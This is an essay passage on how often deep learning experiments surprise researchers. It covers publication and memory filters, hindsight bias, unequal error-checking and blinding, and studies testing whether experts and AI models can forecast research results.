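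The GAN study also shows that a few published numbers can summarize thousands of runs. Testing seven types of GAN on four datasets, with 100 settings each, took 2,800 training runs. Lucic and colleagues then trained the best setting for each of the 28 pairs of GAN type and dataset 50 more times, adding 1,400 runs. The main table reports only 28 average scores. A reader who counted each score as one experiment would miss 99% of the 4,200 runs. The correction formula works only if p and q refer to the same unit, whether that is a published result or a single run.

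Optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's values at each training step, give the clearest example of how a weak baseline can produce an apparent gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. The inventors of recent optimizers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. When Wen's team tuned every optimizer carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. In one widely copied set-up, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer could have shown a twofold gain over that baseline without being any better than well-tuned AdamW.

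Other teams disagree on some details. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found some methods that were consistently worse than AdamW, but it ranked the successful ones differently. Wen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes largely from the number of examples each network processed at a time. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times over well-tuned AdamW, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, when the researchers adjusted the settings properly for each network size. The fading gain that Wen's team found may therefore reflect its choice of settings for larger networks, though neither result supports the threefold claim.

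All these re-tests measure how much published gains shrink, not how often results surprise experts. The two can differ because an inventor may have expected a gain that later disappears, while a gain that astonished everyone may turn out to be real. The re-tests also cover only methods that were already published, so they don't show how many similar ideas failed in private. They do support the general claim that the literature is a biased sample of outcomes.

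### Two fields with complete records

Measuring a filter directly requires a list of all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones. Social scientists have such a list for Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced what happened to 221 of these experiments.

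Researchers had published about 60% of the studies with strong results but only about 20% of those with null results, where the data did not show the predicted effect. Most of the unpublished null results never reached a journal, because researchers had not written up 65% of the null results, compared with about 5% of the strong ones. Studies that were written up had about a 60% chance of publication, whether their results were strong or null. Several researchers told Franco's team that they had dropped a project because they thought a null result had no chance of publication.

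A strong result was therefore about three times as likely as a null result to be published. If surprises in deep learning had the same advantage, and half of the published results were surprises, the true rate would be 25%. For the true rate to be 5%, a surprise would also have to be about six times as likely as other published results to be remembered.

But a strong result isn't necessarily a surprise. The researchers proposed their experiments because they hoped to find an effect, and presumably most of them thought it likely. Only about a fifth of the studies had null results, so a null result may often have surprised the researcher more. In that case the filter removed surprises, and r was below 1. The TESS figures show that researchers censor their own work heavily, but not that this favours unexpected results.

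The filters could be weaker or stronger in deep learning than in survey research. Anyone in machine learning can post a paper online without a journal's approval, which should weaken the second filter, but companies keep many results secret, including successful ones. The first filter may be much stronger than in TESS. Every TESS experiment had passed peer review and used a national sample, and researchers wrote up 35% of the null results. Even if they had written up every strong result, strong results would have been only 2.9 times as likely as null results to pass this filter. Deep learning researchers write up a far smaller share of their routine runs. If they wrote up one in 100, the ratio could be as high as 100.

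The other complete record comes from "nudge units", government teams that test small changes to letters, forms and reminders to see whether more people pay a bill or claim a benefit. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest units in the United States. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in nudge trials published in academic journals.

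Part of this gap arose because the two groups of trials tested different kinds of nudge on different problems. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by the small size of many academic trials, explained about 70% of the gap. Small trials give noisy estimates, so a small trial of a weak nudge can reach statistical significance only if chance exaggerates the effect. A deep learning experiment with one run per method has the same weakness.

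An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, also included forecasts. Most forecasters overestimated the effects the nudge units had found, but people who worked in such units were almost perfectly calibrated on average. They would have seen many ordinary trials, including those with little effect, whereas someone who relied on journals would have seen mainly the successes. If the same holds in deep learning, researchers who run many experiments will be less surprised by typical results than people who know the field from its papers. An AI system trained mostly on published papers would then start with a distorted idea of what usually happens.

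This comparison is about the size of effects, though, so it provides little evidence of how often outcomes surprise people. Nudge trials also measure fairly similar outcomes under fairly stable conditions. Deep learning researchers keep changing their network sizes and training tasks, so a complete record of last year's experiments might be less useful for predicting next year's.

### When it is best to publish surprises

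Frankel and Kasy (2022) argue in *Which Findings Should Be Published?* that favoring surprising results can be the best publication policy, so a literature full of surprises need not reflect dishonesty or bad practice. Journal space and readers' attention are limited. If readers use published findings to make decisions, a result that confirms what they already believe leaves their decisions unchanged, so it is worth less to them than one that changes their beliefs.

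In a simple version of their model, readers start with a best guess μ₀ about the size of some effect. After seeing a study, they would have a new best guess μ₁. They choose an action to match their best guess, and the loss from a mistake grows with its square. The expected benefit of publishing the study is then (μ₁ − μ₀)². If publication costs c, in the same units, a journal should publish the study when

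(μ₁ − μ₀)² ≥ c.

Suppose readers expect a change to a network to have no effect on its score, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an experiment measures the effect with an error whose standard deviation is also 1 point. Readers should then move their estimate halfway towards the measured result. If c is 1, the journal should publish only results at least 2 points from zero. The readers' forecast for the measured result has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the journal will publish about 16% of results. It will publish every result outside the readers' 90% interval, which extends about 2.3 points on either side of zero, and these make up 10% of all results. About 64% of published results will therefore be surprises, even though the readers' forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

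In this example, r is about 16, even though the journal made no mistake and did nothing improper. A deep learning conference that chose papers this way would help researchers decide which methods to change, but it would mislead anyone who counted its papers to find out how often experiments surprise people. Frankel and Kasy recognise this conflict and show that standard statistical inference remains valid only if the decision to publish doesn't depend on the findings, although it may depend on the study's design.

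They also find a reason to publish some results that change nobody's mind. A precise null result can prevent later, noisier studies from misleading readers. In deep learning, a carefully measured routine result could keep a later claim based on a single run from misleading them. The case for leaving out expected results also depends on how much attention it takes to read them. If AI systems could read a laboratory's complete logs with almost no effort, c would be close to zero and the model would favour sharing nearly everything.

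### The story about the sceptics

Memory can be a much stronger filter than publication, because so few results become famous. If people remember one in 1,000 expected results from the published literature, surprises could in principle be up to 1,000 times as likely to be remembered as expected results. The actual ratio might be far lower, since researchers also cite many papers for a useful tool or data set. Famous results can also be hard to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues took 30 of the most cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and found 22 they could try to repeat. With up to 40 hours for each, they reproduced six fully and five partly. Their success depended strongly on whether the original researchers had shared their code, so many of the failures may reflect missing details more than false results.

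The field's most famous story about surprise is older than any of these studies. According to *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, researchers had most of the main technical ideas by 1986 but lacked the data and computing power to show what neural networks could do, and other methods took over. A few researchers carried on for decades and eventually proved wrong the sceptics who had told them that neural networks couldn't do various things. The essay argues that constant retelling of this story has made deep learning researchers too quick to dismiss doubts about other claims, such as the claim that AI can predict crime or job performance.

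The story is true in outline, but it is a single case that people remember because the outsiders won. Suppose sceptics gave each of 20 unfashionable methods a 5% chance of dominating the field. If one of them did, the sceptics would have been well calibrated. People would still tell the story of the successful method the sceptics had dismissed, and few would remember the other 19.

The story also reduces many forecasts to one. A note added to the essay mentions the view that low interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was prudent given the evidence at the time. If a sceptic had predicted every year from 1987 that neural networks would not become the leading method for recognising objects in photographs that year, the first 25 predictions would have been right. The prediction would have failed in 2012, when a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate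 of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. One wrong forecast in 26 is a surprise rate of about 4%, but a research group that skipped the 2012 experiment because of the sceptic's record would have missed the result that changed the field.

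## How surprises go unrecorded, and how errors pass for surprises

Surprising results are more likely to be published and remembered, but some surprises are never recorded. Researchers may persuade themselves afterwards that they expected a result, or keep correcting their code until the result looks normal. They may also drop a promising idea that fails without recording the failure. These habits make surprises look rarer than they are. Errors can make surprises look more common, because a bug or a lucky run can make an ordinary experiment look like a discovery.

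### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff devised a standard test of hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that they would have expected it. Fischhoff (1975) gave people a short account of a historical or clinical event, listed four possible outcomes and asked how likely each one was. Some readers also got a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. He split these readers into four groups and told each group a different outcome, so three groups were misinformed. If readers in a misinformed group still thought their outcome had been likely all along, the reason can't have been that it was the true one.

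It can be reasonable to change a forecast after seeing a result. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red balls and two blue ones, putting each back, and then draws another blue. If all mixes seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is blue should rise from 50% before the fifth draw to 57% after it. A researcher who sees an unexpected result should likewise revise their forecast for the next experiment, but it is a mistake for them to think they held the revised forecast before seeing the result.

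In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) applied the idea to research findings in three experiments. Participants read how some scientific studies were designed. One group then saw the results, while the other considered the same results as possibilities. The first group found the results less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the study. Asking people to explain how a study could have come out the opposite way reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Slovic and Fischhoff saw that this matters for research funding, because it gives scientists grounds to object when an observer says a result was so predictable that nobody needed to run the study.

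*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports that a close repeat of the first of these experiments, with 608 people, found the effect again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the effect's average size as 0.40 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who knew a result found it more predictable than did about 66% of those who didn't know it. The bias is moderate but large enough to distort a count of surprises.

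Other attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications of Fischhoff's 1975 study, one successful and two failed. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) asked 112 online workers and 166 psychology students about four studies, such as one on whether early exposure to television delays children's language. Among the online workers, those who hadn't seen the results gave the highest average surprise ratings for all four studies, but the difference was clearly significant for only one. The students' ratings showed no reliable difference. Every participant had to explain an alternative outcome before giving a rating, and Munnich's team suspects that this removed the bias. None of these experiments tested machine learning researchers, who may be more or less prone to hindsight bias.

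Explanations probably make hindsight bias worse. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Wong, in which people read about 12 studies of teaching methods and saw either the real result of each or its opposite. They rated a result as more obvious when it came with an explanation. Deep learning researchers usually publish an explanation with their results. A student today who learns about double descent alongside a derivation of the peak will probably underestimate how strange the curve looked in 2019.

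A researcher who made a forecast without writing it down may also misremember it. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants stated their expectations, learned the outcome and then tried to recall their expectations. Their memories shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points on average, although they also rated the outcomes as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. If a researcher's memory of a probability shifted from 6% to 13%, a rise of 7 percentage points, the outcome would no longer count as a surprise under a 10% cut-off.

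Warning people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. The essay *Hindsight bias* argues that people have to write down their predictions in advance, because a model is tested by how much probability it gave to what happened, and people later overestimate that probability. In deep learning, researchers should write down their predictions before the run starts, since they can usually watch the error fall during training and could adjust a later prediction to match.

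### Unequal checking

Researchers tend to look for mistakes when a result is unexpected and to stop looking when it seems right. The physicist Richard Feynman gave a well-known example in a 1974 speech. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and according to Feynman, later measurements rose gradually towards the correct value instead of reaching it at once. He said this happened because physicists who got a figure well above Millikan's searched for a reason it might be wrong, while those who got a figure close to his didn't look so hard.

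The same habit would leave a deep learning team with undetected errors that mostly agree with its predictions. Suppose 100 of the team's runs contain a bug, and 50 of them give an unexpected score while the other 50 give about the score the team predicted. The team investigates all the unexpected scores and finds 45 of the bugs. It investigates only a few of the other runs and finds five. The log then contains 50 wrong results, and 45 of them agree with the team's predictions. Some of those 45 runs might have produced a true surprise if the code had been correct.

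Unequal checking can also hide a real surprise when the run had no bug. Suppose a researcher expects a data filter to raise a model's score, but the score falls. The researcher tries a new random seed, then a different learning rate, then a slightly different set of test questions, and stops as soon as the filter appears to help. If each change has an independent 20% chance of producing the expected result by luck, five changes will produce it at least once 67% of the time. The researcher will probably record that the filter works and that the first run had a problem.

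Unexpected results are more likely to be wrong, so it makes sense to check them more carefully. Evans did this when he suspected that training on insecure code had merely broken the model, and his team's controls made the finding more convincing. The harm comes when researchers use the result to decide whether to stop checking.

Particle physicists often use a remedy called blind analysis. The analysis program adds a secret random number to the result before displaying it. The number stays the same between tests, so the physicist can see whether a change to the code has moved the result, but not whether the result agrees with theory. Suppose theorists expect a quantity to be below 1% and the program displays 3%. The cause could be new physics, a bug, or a large secret number, so the physicist has no reason to search for bugs harder than if the program had displayed 0.5%. Once the code is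 final and the planned checks are complete, colleagues give permission to reveal the result without the secret number. Bugs can survive this process, but the search for them no longer depends on whether the physicist likes the result.

Machine learning researchers could use a form of blinding when they compare two methods. A script could randomly label the methods A and B and hide which was which. The researchers would choose the test questions, decide which crashed runs to exclude and look for errors in both methods before learning which one was new. They would still have to watch the training error, or they might not notice that a run had broken down. Blinding would therefore work best when the final score measured something that the training error didn't reveal.

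Blinding would be less useful for exploration. Researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment, so they can't keep every result hidden for long. Betley found emergent misalignment by asking questions outside the planned test, and no script could have blinded a measurement that nobody had planned. Graders needn't know which model wrote the answers, but someone first has to notice that the answers are worth grading. A team might therefore explore without blinding and use it only to confirm results that a large decision depends on.

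Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before an experiment, faces a similar difficulty. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on machine learning from psychology's reproducibility crisis*, recommend it for deep learning but accept that researchers can't easily predict which settings will work best. They suggest that researchers state in advance how they will search for settings, and clearly separate exploratory work from hypothesis tests. Karl and colleagues report that preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need flexibility. Blinding might be easier in an automated laboratory than among people, because the operators could withhold the scores from the program that checks the code.

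### Unreported failures

A failed experiment is a surprise only if the researcher was confident that it would succeed. There is some evidence from cancer research that scientists are too confident. WGBH's *Scientists are not so hot at predicting which cancer studies will succeed* (2017) describes a study in which most of the researchers surveyed overestimated how often repeats of cancer experiments would find effects as significant as the original ones. Experts predicted about as well as trainees, and people who knew the particular field best did somewhat worse. Kimmelman, one of the researchers behind the study, suggested that the forecasters had trusted the original reports too much or overestimated other laboratories' ability to follow the instructions.

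If deep learning researchers are similarly optimistic about their own ideas, many of their surprises will be failures. Suppose they give each of 100 ideas a 92% chance of working, but only 60 work. They gave each of the 40 failures an 8% chance of happening, so all 40 are surprises under a 10% cut-off. If the researchers publish 40% of the successes and 5% of the failures, the literature will contain 24 successes and two failures. Surprises make up 40% of all results but only 8% of published ones, and r in the correction formula is one eighth. A preference for publishing positive results could exaggerate the surprise rate in other cases, but here it makes the published rate much too low.

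There are a few outlets for such failures. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosts a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" The workshop's 2023 meeting was about the failures of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. A separate workshop covers negative results in language processing. Some researchers also report failures in papers about successes. Karl and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi with a section on changes that didn't work. They also cite a 2022 competition in counting the animals in wildlife photographs, whose organisers asked entrants to share surprising negative results.

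These outlets can take only a small share of the field's failures, and reporting a failure properly takes a lot of work. Karl and colleagues say that a surprising negative result needs especially careful experiments and accessible code, because readers will suspect that a poor implementation caused the failure. This is reasonable, but it could take weeks, whereas dropping the idea takes no time. In psychology, where researchers face similar incentives, Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 people in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. They note that someone could easily run the same survey in machine learning.

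Failures of well-known methods are easier to publish than failures of new ones. Karl and colleagues cite adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. That result, published in 2014, showed a weakness in networks that many people already used, and a field of research grew from it. If a researcher's new design had failed just as unexpectedly, few people would have had a reason to read about it.

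Companies, which now produce most of the significant models, also keep results secret. A company that discovers an unexpectedly cheap way to train a model has a commercial reason not to tell its rivals. It may also keep quiet about an expensive failure and let them repeat it. If five companies each try the same promising idea and it unexpectedly fails every time, outsiders may not hear of any of these surprises. But secrecy also hides routine runs, so it makes surprises look rarer only if companies are more likely to withhold a surprise than an expected result.

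### False surprises

Some apparent surprises are errors. A good model can get a terrible score because a bug in the code cuts off its answers before grading them. A lucky or unlucky random seed can also produce a false surprise. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of prediction contests on the website Kaggle, which found that in several of them the winner's gain was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Test questions can also leak into the training data, and a model may then do far better than expected because it has memorised the answers.

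When true surprises are rare, even a low rate of error can produce most of the apparent ones. Suppose 2% of runs hold a true surprise, and 4% of the rest look surprising because of an error. In 1,000 runs, there are 20 true surprises and about 39 false ones. If all the true surprises are visible, the share of apparent surprises that are real is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04) = 34%.

So only about a third of the apparent surprises are real. If true surprises occurred in 0.5% of runs and the error rate stayed the same, that share would fall to 11%.

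Repeating the surprising runs would help, but how much depends on what caused the errors. If half of the 39 false surprises came from unlucky seeds and the rest from bugs and leaks, new seeds might remove about 20 of them. The bugs and leaks would produce the same wrong answers, because the code and data would not have changed. The team would still have 20 true surprises and about 19 false ones, and someone would have to rewrite the code or collect new test questions to tell them apart.

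A false surprise is a poor argument for running experiments. The forecaster may have been right about how the method would work and wrong only about the number a faulty test would produce. In that case, a team that trusted the forecast and skipped the run would have made the better decision. Anyone using the surprise rate to decide whether to skip experiments should therefore exclude false surprises where possible.

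### The net bias

Famous results probably make surprises look more common than they are, because unexpected results are more likely to become famous. Hindsight bias rarely removes these surprises from the record, since people remember how surprised everyone was. Errors are probably a smaller problem for the best-known cases. Other researchers have reproduced double descent, grokking and emergent misalignment, so a bug or a lucky seed is unlikely to explain any of them. A striking claim based on a single run by one team deserves much less trust.

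A laboratory's private record doesn't depend on publication, so it can include failures that outsiders never hear about. Whether it overcounts or undercounts surprises depends mainly on how the laboratory makes forecasts and checks results. Suppose two laboratories each do the same 1,000 runs, with 20 true surprises and 39 false ones. The first checks unexpected results thoroughly but writes down no forecasts. Its checks remove 35 of the false surprises, but its researchers also "fix" four of the true ones and later decide that they had expected half of the remaining surprises. The second writes down its forecasts but checks lightly, removing 19 of the false surprises and losing two of the true ones.

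| | Thorough checks, no written forecasts | Light checks, written forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| True surprises recorded | 8 | 18 |
| False surprises recorded | 2 | 20 |
| Total recorded | 10 | 38 |
| True surprises that occurred | 20 | 20 |

The first laboratory records half as many surprises as occurred, and the second almost twice as many. Most laboratories are probably closer to the first, since researchers seldom write down numerical forecasts and have good reason to investigate odd results. Their records and their researchers' impressions therefore probably understate how often surprises occur. But this is a judgement about habits, and no published study appears to have measured how many surprises a deep learning laboratory explains away, or how many errors it mistakes for surprises. To find out, a laboratory would need to write forecasts for all its runs and check a random sample of expected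 results as thoroughly as the unexpected ones, which would take computing and staff time away from new experiments.

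## Prediction tests on published comparisons and on research logs

How predictable experiments seem depends on which ones a test includes. Some tests use comparisons from published papers, which were selected in ways that favour striking results. Others use research logs, which also contain dull results and sometimes crashes. One large test on published comparisons included human experts, but the tests on logs have mostly measured how well AI models predict results.

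### Experts and pairs of published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to predict which of two ideas had scored higher on more of the benchmarks. (The lead author, Jiaxin Wen, is not the Wen who led the optimizer tests.) A typical pair was two methods of jailbreaking a language model. The pairs covered five topics in language processing, with five experts for each topic. About two thirds of the experts had published on their topic. All the experts read a summary of each idea without its results and spent about nine minutes on each answer.

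In the preprint of June 2025, the majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. Wen's team also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarized related papers. This system was right on 29 of the 45, or 64.4%. The best expert in each topic would have been right on 27, but that figure overstates their skill because the team identified the best experts by their scores on the same pairs.

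With so few pairs, the margin of error is wide. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of a share p based on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 7.5 percentage points for the experts. The 95% interval runs from about 34% to 63% for the experts and from about 50% to 78% for the system. The experts could therefore have had some real skill, and the system could have had almost none.

The experts and the system answered the same questions, so the best comparison uses only the pairs on which they disagreed. If their answers were independent, then given their scores they would disagree on about 23 of the 45 pairs, with the system right on 15 and the experts on eight. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. If they disagreed on fewer pairs, the evidence for the system would be stronger, but it would still come from one small set.

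Individual experts agreed with the majority vote 75% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The experts therefore seem to have shared some intuitions, but these didn't help them pick the winners. One may have been respect for difficult mathematics, because Wen and colleagues found that experts were often misled when the more mathematical idea was the worse one.

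### Which pairs entered the test

Wen's team took its pairs from papers at leading conferences and compared two ideas only if the same paper had tested both. The team left out comparisons on fewer than three benchmarks and those that ended in a tie. Ties would have made the questions harder to score, but small differences are common in research. When Zhao's team re-tested changes to the Transformer, seven of 19 scored within two standard deviations of the baseline. In Wen's test, an expert who correctly expected two ideas to perform about equally well could not say so.

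Researchers seldom publish a paper in which their own method loses, so a forecaster who could tell which idea was the paper's own would do well by always choosing it. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the summaries and found that their system did about as well when the older idea won as when the newer one did, which suggests that it didn't rely on this shortcut. The 45 pairs were harder than most, at least for the system, which was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. The experts might also have done better on the full set, so their 48.9% isn't comparable with that 77%.

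The scoring rule was stricter for models than for people. Wen's team asked each model every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, and one that always chose the first idea would score zero. The experts answered each question once, so random guessing would score 50%.

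We can work out how much the rule costs a model. Let c be the share of questions that it answers correctly in both orders, and i the share on which its answer changes with the order. A changed answer is right in exactly one of the two orders, so the model's average accuracy when asked once is

c + i/2.

The system's 64.4% is c, so its accuracy under the experts' conditions was at least that high. The rule also makes models that weren't fine-tuned look worse than they were. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues describe as close to guessing. It would have scored higher if asked once, unless its answers never changed with the order. GPT-4.1 and the other models they tested without fine-tuning are all from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

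Fine-tuning on the winners and losers of past comparisons raised GPT-4.1's score from 51.9% to 77% on the full set. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%. This kind of fine-tuning may help little unless the model already has a good deal of information about recent research.

Wen's team also ran a small test that was free of publication bias. In an earlier study, researchers had implemented 35 ideas for new ways to prompt a language model, spending an average of 103 hours on each. About half the ideas came from an AI model and half from people. The researchers recorded the results whether or not the ideas worked, and nobody had released them. The system was right on 21 of the 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline that didn't end in a tie (63.6%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 80%). The team doesn't report how often the baseline won, so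 a forecaster who always picked the baseline might have done just as well.

### Pairs from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) draws its comparisons from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. It uses 11,488 pairs of ideas, including 869 kept for testing. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters chose the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which was not fine-tuned for the task. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea whichever of the two was presented first.

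Mule's team measured the gap between two ideas in standard deviations of the scores on the same leaderboard. The fine-tuned model was right on 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and on about 85% of pairs two or three apart. But the team left out pairs less than 0.8 standard deviations apart. If the scores on a leaderboard follow a bell curve, about 43% of randomly chosen pairs are closer than that. Researchers often test small changes to a method that already works, and most of those comparisons would be among the excluded pairs. The model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons is therefore probably lower than 77%.

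A forecaster could also pick many leaderboard winners by guessing which method is newer, without understanding why it won. People usually submit a method because it improves on earlier ones, so newer methods tend to rank higher. Mule and colleagues found that nearly all their trained models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the largest gaps. One model's explanations sometimes cited an idea's recency, although the summaries gave no dates.

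The fine-tuned model did much worse outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5, and the best of the team's other models scored 49.1%. This test included close pairs, so part of the drop may come from harder questions. Mule's team also tested its models on the pairs from Wen's team, and the best scored 67.5%. That set had by then grown to 1,750 pairs, from 1,585 in the 2025 preprint. Wen's paper later appeared at NeurIPS, and its final figures may differ from the preprint's.

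Neither team asked its forecasters for probabilities, so we can't tell how many results were surprises. The experts' score of 48.9% would mean a surprise rate of zero if they regarded every pair as a toss-up, but 51% if they were more than 90% sure of every answer.

### Predicting scores in TasteVal

The log from TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's set of research problems, has fewer of these filters. Its eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. A human expert or an AI model acts as the "Researcher", who describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second AI model, the "Coder", writes and runs all the code. The Coder is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the tasks with 24 experts and 20 models, mainly to compare how efficiently they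 used computing time.

They then used the log to test forecasts, sampling 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four of the tasks. People had proposed some of the experiments, and AI models had proposed the rest. The forecaster was always an AI model. It received a description of the next experiment and the scores of earlier ones in the same run, and predicted the next score.

The tasks use different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the amount that scores had been changing:

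scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores.

Suppose the earlier scores in a run were 3.30, 3.20 and 3.26. They changed by 0.10 and then by 0.06, or 0.08 on average. If the model predicts 3.20 for the next experiment and the result is 3.16, the error is 0.04 and the scaled error is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn counted any scaled error above 2 as 2, so a few extreme results wouldn't dominate the average.

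Two simple rules served as baselines for the models. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and predicting that it would equal the best score so far gave 0.561. If scores kept changing by as much as before, the first rule's error would be around 1. The cap lowers the average somewhat, but 0.608 still suggests that changes usually shrink as a run goes on. A forecaster can therefore look fairly accurate by predicting little change.

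To estimate the noise floor, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new random seeds. They calculated that a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have a scaled error of 0.211. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average error of such a forecaster is

s√(2/π) ≈ 0.8s.

The standard deviation of the noise was therefore about a quarter of a typical earlier change. The true noise floor is higher, because the estimate doesn't include the variation that arises if the Coder turns the same description into slightly different programs, as it might.

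According to Jaffe and Sherburn, models have closed half the gap between the error of the last-score rule (0.608) and the noise floor (0.211), which would put their error at about 0.41. Measured from the better rule, which has an error of 0.561, they would have closed about 43% of the gap.

Even that may overstate how well the model does. If noise and forecasting mistakes are independent and both follow bell curves, the squares of their average sizes add. The mistakes alone would then average √(0.608² − 0.211²) = 0.57 for the last-score rule and √(0.41² − 0.211²) = 0.35 for the model. By this calculation, the model removes about 38% of the last-score rule's avoidable error, and most of the model's remaining error isn't noise.

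Jaffe and Sherburn's sample leaves out experiments from the runs that the Coder failed to carry out properly and those whose descriptions referred to earlier experiments. Many of the latter were probably small follow-ups that would have been easy to predict. The sample also leaves out experiments with fewer than two earlier scores, when a forecaster knows least about the task. These last two omissions affect the measured error in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

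### Predicting the effect of a proposed change

Bansal and colleagues asked a similar question about eight past Kaggle competitions. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to working programs, implemented them and ran each one once, for at most 15 minutes. Five models then read each program and the proposed change and predicted the new score. The team dropped 19 changes because the run failed or a forecasting model gave no usable answer, which left 269. To combine results across competitions, the team measured each change in score in units of σ, the standard deviation of all the score changes in the same competition.

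Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made the best forecasts. Its R², the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, was 0.49, so its forecasts accounted for about half of the variance in outcomes. It also predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the ideas. The other four models had R² values between 0.13 and 0.41 and predicted the direction correctly for 69% to 78%.

These figures give a rough idea of how wide a calibrated forecast interval has to be. Suppose the outcomes follow a bell curve and we adjust Opus 5.5's forecasts to fit them as well as possible. The remaining uncertainty then has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49) = 0.71σ, so a 90% interval extends about 1.2σ on either side of the forecast. Someone who knew only how much changes usually vary would need 1.6σ on either side, so using the model's forecasts makes the interval 29% narrower.

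On the same assumptions, Opus 5.5 could be 90% sure of the direction only when it predicted a change of more than about 0.9σ, which would happen for roughly one idea in five. This is probably too pessimistic, because a bell curve with this R² implies that the model would get the direction right 75% of the time, and it got 82% right. Even so, predicting most directions correctly is much easier than being nearly certain of any one of them.

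Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For changes that turned out to be +2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about +1.2σ. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will appear to underestimate the largest changes, because they are large partly due to luck or unknown causes that nobody could have foreseen. The gap therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were too cautious.

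A short calculation shows what to expect. Let f be a calibrated forecast and y the outcome, so that y = f + e, where the error e is unrelated to f. The slope of the line that relates forecasts to outcomes is then

Cov(f, y)/Var(y) = Var(f)/Var(y) = R².

A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so its forecasts were a little too far from zero. When it predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change was about 0.49/0.61 = 0.8σ on average. For the other four models, the average change was between 0.6σ and 0.7σ. A team using these forecasts should move them towards zero, but should also expect the most extreme results to be larger than forecast.

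The mix of ideas was artificial. Bansal's team asked the models to improve the score with half of their ideas and to worsen it with the other half, using changes that a competent researcher might suggest. This gave a good spread of outcomes, but researchers don't normally try to make their results worse. It may also be easier to recognise a bad idea than to tell a good idea from a useless one.

A forecaster who knew only whether each idea was meant to improve or worsen the score would have been right about 74% of the time. Among ideas meant to improve the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's did, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Between 15% and 27% of the ideas meant to worsen the score improved it. The forecasters didn't know what the proposers intended, but Opus 5.5 still beat the 74% baseline by about eight points, while the two weakest models fell below it.

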